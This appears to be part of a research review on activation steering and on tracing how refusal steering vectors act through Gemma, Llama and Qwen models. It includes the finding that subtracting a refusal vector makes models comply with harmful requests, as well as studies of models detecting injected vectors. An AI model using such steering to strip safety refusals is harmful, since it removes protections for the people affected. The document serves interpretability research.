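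The path that an edit takes can matter as well as its length. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle with a radius of 1. A straight line between opposite points on the circle passes through the center, which is at a distance of 1 from every activation the model produces for a real day, while a path around the circle stays closer to those activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared the two approaches on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", using a curved surface fitted to the model's natural activations. Steering along the surface kept the model's output probabilities close to those it gives without any edit, whereas straight-line steering moved them far away. An added vector can therefore work badly even when the model uses the feature it represents, because the vector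 moves the activation off the surface.

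## Tracing a steering vector's effect through the network

Comparing steered and natural activations shows how far an edit moves the residual stream, but not which later components turn the altered stream into different text. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced those components for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their results are the strongest evidence that a steering vector acts through a limited part of the network. They added a difference-in-means refusal vector to every prompt and reply token at one middle layer in each model, which made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect on harmful requests.

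### Patching between steered and unsteered runs

Activation patching usually compares runs on two different prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the model twice on the same text, once with the steering vector and once without it. The two runs are identical up to the steering layer, so any later difference comes from the vector.

They treated everything from that layer on as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the steered residual stream and the final step that produces the logits, and each node connects to the later ones. As in path patching, an experimenter can replace what one node receives from an earlier node with the corresponding value from the other run, without changing the rest. Each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. The queries and keys determine how much the head reads from each position, and the values determine what it copies from there.

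A refusal runs to many words, whereas most circuit studies score a single predicted token. The team therefore had the steered model write a reply and then gave that reply to both runs, so that at each position both predicted the next token from the same preceding text. They skipped positions where both runs preferred the same token. At the others, they measured the margin

m = (logit of the steered run's preferred token) − (logit of the unsteered run's preferred token)

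and scored each connection by how much m rises when the unsteered run receives that connection's value from the steered run. They averaged the scores over all positions and replies. They also did the reverse, taking replies from the unsteered model and moving unsteered values into the steered run. In Gemma, the scores draw on about 180 prompts and roughly 40,000 reply tokens.

Qwen has 195,865 connections after the steering layer, too many to patch one at a time, so the team estimated the scores from gradients:

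score ≈ (steered output of u − unsteered output of u) · g

Here u is the component where the connection starts, and g is the rate at which m changes with the input to the component where the connection ends, averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and full. The averaging matters when an effect levels off. Suppose a connection's value rises from 0 to 2 under steering, and m equals that value but can't exceed 1, so the true effect is 1. The rate of change is 1 without steering and 0 at full strength, so using only one of these rates would give a score of 2 or 0. Averaged over the whole range, the rate is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the true effect.

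### How many connections the effect needs

To build a circuit, the team took the highest-scoring connections and dropped any that didn't lie on an unbroken path from the steering layer to the output. They then steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with circuit only − m unsteered) / (m fully steered − m unsteered)

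If the margin is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 when only the circuit responds, the circuit reproduces 8.5 points of the 10-point increase, so its faithfulness is 85%. The team used 85% as the threshold for a faithful circuit.

| Model | Connections from the steering layer on | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 10.8% |
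| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8.2% |

When the team instead let everything except the circuit respond to the vector, faithfulness was near zero. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient for the steering effect, and also necessary. Since the other connections achieve almost nothing on their own, the 15% of the effect that the circuit alone doesn't reproduce must depend on the circuit and those connections acting together.

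In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice the size of the faithful ones recovered less than 10% of the effect. This is weaker evidence for localization than it seems, because random circuits would do badly even if the effect were spread evenly over all paths. In Gemma, a random circuit of that size contains about a fifth of the connections, so it keeps both steps of a two-step path only about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The selected circuit is better evidence, since it recovers 85% of the effect with 10% of the connections, which wouldn't be possible if the effect were spread evenly.

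Faithfulness here measures how strongly the model favors the next token of an existing reply. It doesn't show that the model would generate its own refusal if only the circuit responded to the steering vector.

### Three vectors, largely the same circuit

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer, one to make example replies more likely and the other to favor one of two contrasting replies. The three vectors in each model had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more.

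The overlap measure divides the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit, so it can be high even when most of the larger circuit is not shared. For example, if circuits of 300 and 1,200 connections share 270, their overlap is 90%, although the larger circuit has 930 connections that the smaller one lacks. In a stricter test, the team steered with one vector but let only another vector's circuit respond, and most of the effect remained.

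Quite different vectors can therefore produce refusal through the same later components. This supports Joad and colleagues' suggestion that refusal directions share a core, though some of the similarity may come from the experiment's design. The trained vectors partly learned to reproduce the effects of the difference in means, because their training data included replies the models wrote while steered with it. All three vectors also lead to similar refusal phrases, and connections that promote those phrases would score highly for any of them.

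The vectors may also differ mainly in parts that later layers hardly use. Using the same gradients, Cheng and colleagues set most of each vector's entries to zero. Steering kept most of its effect with about 85% of the entries zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. The remaining entries overlapped across the three vectors more than expected by chance. In Gemma, however, steering also still worked after about 40% of the entries were zeroed at random, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the vectors carry the refusal signal redundantly.

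### What heads copy and where they read from

The steering vector could change which positions an attention head reads from or what the head copies from them. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues froze the attention scores, which set how much each head reads from each position. For every new token, they ran the model without the vector, stored the attention scores, and then ran the model again with the vector and the stored scores.

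Steering still worked when the attention scores were frozen. When steered toward refusal with frozen scores, Gemma, Llama and Qwen answered 3%, 14% and 7% of harmless requests, compared with 0%, 3% and 2% under normal steering. Averaged over harmless and harmful requests, freezing the scores lowered steering success by 8.83 percentage points (the paper writes 8.83%). Freezing the values that heads copy lowered it by 64 points, and the models then answered 57%, 99% and 49% of harmless requests. Steering therefore changes what heads pass on much more than where they read from. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs lowered success by 45 points, so the vector doesn't act only through heads.

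Part of this result follows from adding the same vector at every token. A head's output is a weighted average of the activations it reads, multiplied by a fixed matrix W. The weights aⱼ are the attention scores and add up to 1. If s is the steering vector and xⱼ the activation at position j, then, leaving aside the rescaling by LayerNorm,

Σ aⱼ(xⱼ + s)W = Σ aⱼxⱼW + sW

The vector's direct contribution is sW, whatever the attention weights are. This wouldn't hold if an experimenter steered at a single token, as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors. A head that gave that token a weight of 0.1 would pass on only a tenth of sW.

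To see what individual heads do with the vector, Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens, multiplying each contribution sW by the model's output matrix to find which tokens it promotes. One head in Gemma promoted words related to "forbidden" for all three vectors, even though the lens showed nothing meaningful for one of the vectors itself. Another head worked against the edit, since its contribution promoted harm-related words only when the team reversed the contribution's sign. The team picked these examples from each head's top 20 tokens, and the full lists contain many unrelated words.

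### Whether ordinary refusals use the same circuit

Cheng and colleagues did not compare their circuits with one for unsteered refusal, so the results don't show that a model uses the same connections when it refuses a harmful request on its own. Each circuit carries the vector's effect, and because the graph starts at the steering layer, it can't include anything that recognizes a request as harmful before that layer.

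The tests on harmful requests come closest to ordinary refusal. In those, the team started from a steered run in which the model would have complied and restored unsteered values, which moved the model back toward its own refusal. But the two runs still differ only because of the vector, so any component whose output the vector doesn't change scores zero. Suppose a model refuses when a sum reaches 5, an MLP always contributes 3, and the steering vector adds 4. The MLP scores zero because it contributes 3 in both runs, although the steered model wouldn't refuse without it. The faithfulness test doesn't reveal the omission either, because it keeps everything outside the circuit at its unsteered value instead of removing it. High faithfulness shows that a tenth of the connections can carry the change when the rest of the model is intact, but not that they could produce a refusal without the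 rest.

Contributions like that MLP's may be common in practice. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured how closely component outputs in refusal circuits align with the refusal direction. The MLPs generally wrote toward refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads did so only on harmful ones. The paper suggests that the MLPs supply a constant signal and the heads adjust it to the content of the request.

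*SafeEvo* (2026) reports circuits for unsteered refusal in three pretrained models that refused 15% to 48% of a set of harmful queries without safety training. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the model's parameters, and removing it lowered the refusal rate to 0%. The circuits by themselves refused 100% of the queries, far more than the full models did, so they don't reproduce the models' behavior closely. A circuit that refused every query, harmful or not, would get the same score. These figures can't be compared directly with those for steering because the study used different models and counted parameters instead of connections. To connect the two, researchers would need to trace steered and unsteered refusal in the same model. They could then test whether removing the steering circuit's connections also stops refusals of harmful requests when no vector is added.

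### Whether thousands of connections are compact

The circuits look smaller than they are when measured by the share of all possible connections they include, because between 69% and 81% of those connections lead to queries or keys, which steering hardly uses. For the difference in means, the table shows what share of the possible connections to each kind of destination the circuits include, calculated from the paper's counts and rounded.

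| Connections leading to | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| Keys | under 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Values | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| MLPs | 66% | 78% | 87% |
| Final output | 92% | 81% | 94% |

Without the queries and keys, the circuits include 25% to 30% of the possible connections. Gemma has 88 heads and 11 MLPs after the steering point, and at least 91 of these 99 components connect directly to the output in its circuit. A circuit with 10% of the connections therefore involves more than 90% of the later components. By comparison, in the phase-bit experiment by Shih and colleagues, a single attention connection carried most of an edit's effect in one version of the task.

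Cheng and colleagues describe the circuits as "highly localized", which is fair if it means that most connections don't matter for the steering effect. The essential part may be smaller than the counts suggest. In Llama and Qwen, about 44% of the circuit's connections lead to queries or keys, but freezing all attention scores did little harm, so many of these connections probably contribute almost nothing. Still, the circuits are far from a small set of parts that someone could delete to remove a behavior. They also treat each MLP as a single unit, although each contains thousands of neurons, and the team didn't examine the MLPs in depth.

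### Steering for mathematics at different layers

Cheng and colleagues added all three refusal vectors at the same layer in each model and acknowledge that they didn't test other layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, suggests that the choice of layer could matter. The researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, to train a vector at one layer at a time while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 14.3% of questions correctly across six benchmarks before training and 43.8% after the researchers trained all of its weights. Training a single vector instead raised accuracy to between 35.1% and 40.1% at 25 of the model's 28 layers.

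The exceptions don't help locate reasoning. Steering at two neighboring layers gave only about 21% accuracy, and the researchers traced the lower accuracy to a LayerNorm step that the vectors passed through soon afterwards. At the last layer, the vector raised accuracy to 29.4%, mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt without steering produced about three quarters of the gain.

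In Llama 3.1 8B, single steering vectors raised accuracy from 11.7% to between 20.1% and 24.7% at every layer except the last. However, the unedited model scored 21.5% when it always chose its most likely token instead of sampling. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the output less random.

Similar accuracy at many layers could mean that an early vector turns into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network. Sinii and colleagues tested this by comparing the shift each vector caused at every later layer with the vector trained at that layer. In Qwen, the shift caused by steering at layer 14 had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to the vector for layer 15, but only 0.11 to the vector for layer 20 and 0.09 to that for layer 26. The researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

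The effects of steering at different layers become similar near the output, though. At the final layer, the average shifts caused by steering at any two layers other than the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. If refusal vectors behave the same way, circuits for different steering layers might share their last steps and differ in the earlier ones. A circuit traced from one layer would then describe one of several routes to the behavior.

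### Models that detect injected vectors

An added vector's effect can also be much harder to trace to particular parts of the network. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report when someone had added a vector for a concept such as "love" to their activations, and to name the concept. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that were not in its training data, named 71.2% of the concepts, and raised no false alarms.

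They then looked for the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B by adding vectors at layer 28 of 42. Ablating the five most important attention heads in any one later layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. Instead, the shifts caused by different concepts gradually turned toward one shared direction. Their average cosine similarity to it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at the last layer.

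The researchers predicted the turn with a single linear formula, the same for every concept, that converts an added vector into the shift it causes at the last layer. For new concepts, the predicted shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the real ones. Adding the predicted shift at the last layer gave a detection probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 for a normal steered run. Adding the original vector there gave 0.326, no better than random noise. The predicted shift is therefore sufficient for detection, but this doesn't identify the components that produce the shift in a normal steered run.

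Freezing attention outputs gave more evidence that the process is spread over many layers. With an anger vector, the detection probability was 0.723. It fell to 0.535 when the researchers held attention head outputs at their unsteered values in the first two layers after the steered one, and came close to the unsteered level of 0.348 only when they did so in all 13 later layers. This is consistent with the refusal results, in which freezing attention scores had little effect, because freezing outputs also stops heads from passing on altered content.

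Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that detection doesn't depend on a localized circuit. Their head ablations support this only weakly, because they removed heads from only one layer at a time. Backup heads in other layers could have compensated, as they do in the IOI circuit, and the researchers mention self-repair. The training may also have spread the mechanism out, because it adjusted attention and MLP weights throughout the model.

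Two later studies describe more compact mechanisms for the same ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied open models that could sometimes detect added vectors and traced detection to two stages. Features soon after the edit respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "No". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a sparse circuit of individual attention heads that recurs in three model families. The studies differ in their models, training and units of analysis, so it isn't clear whether the mechanisms also differ. Ablating heads jointly across layers in the models trained to detect vectors would show whether those models also depend on a small set of heads.
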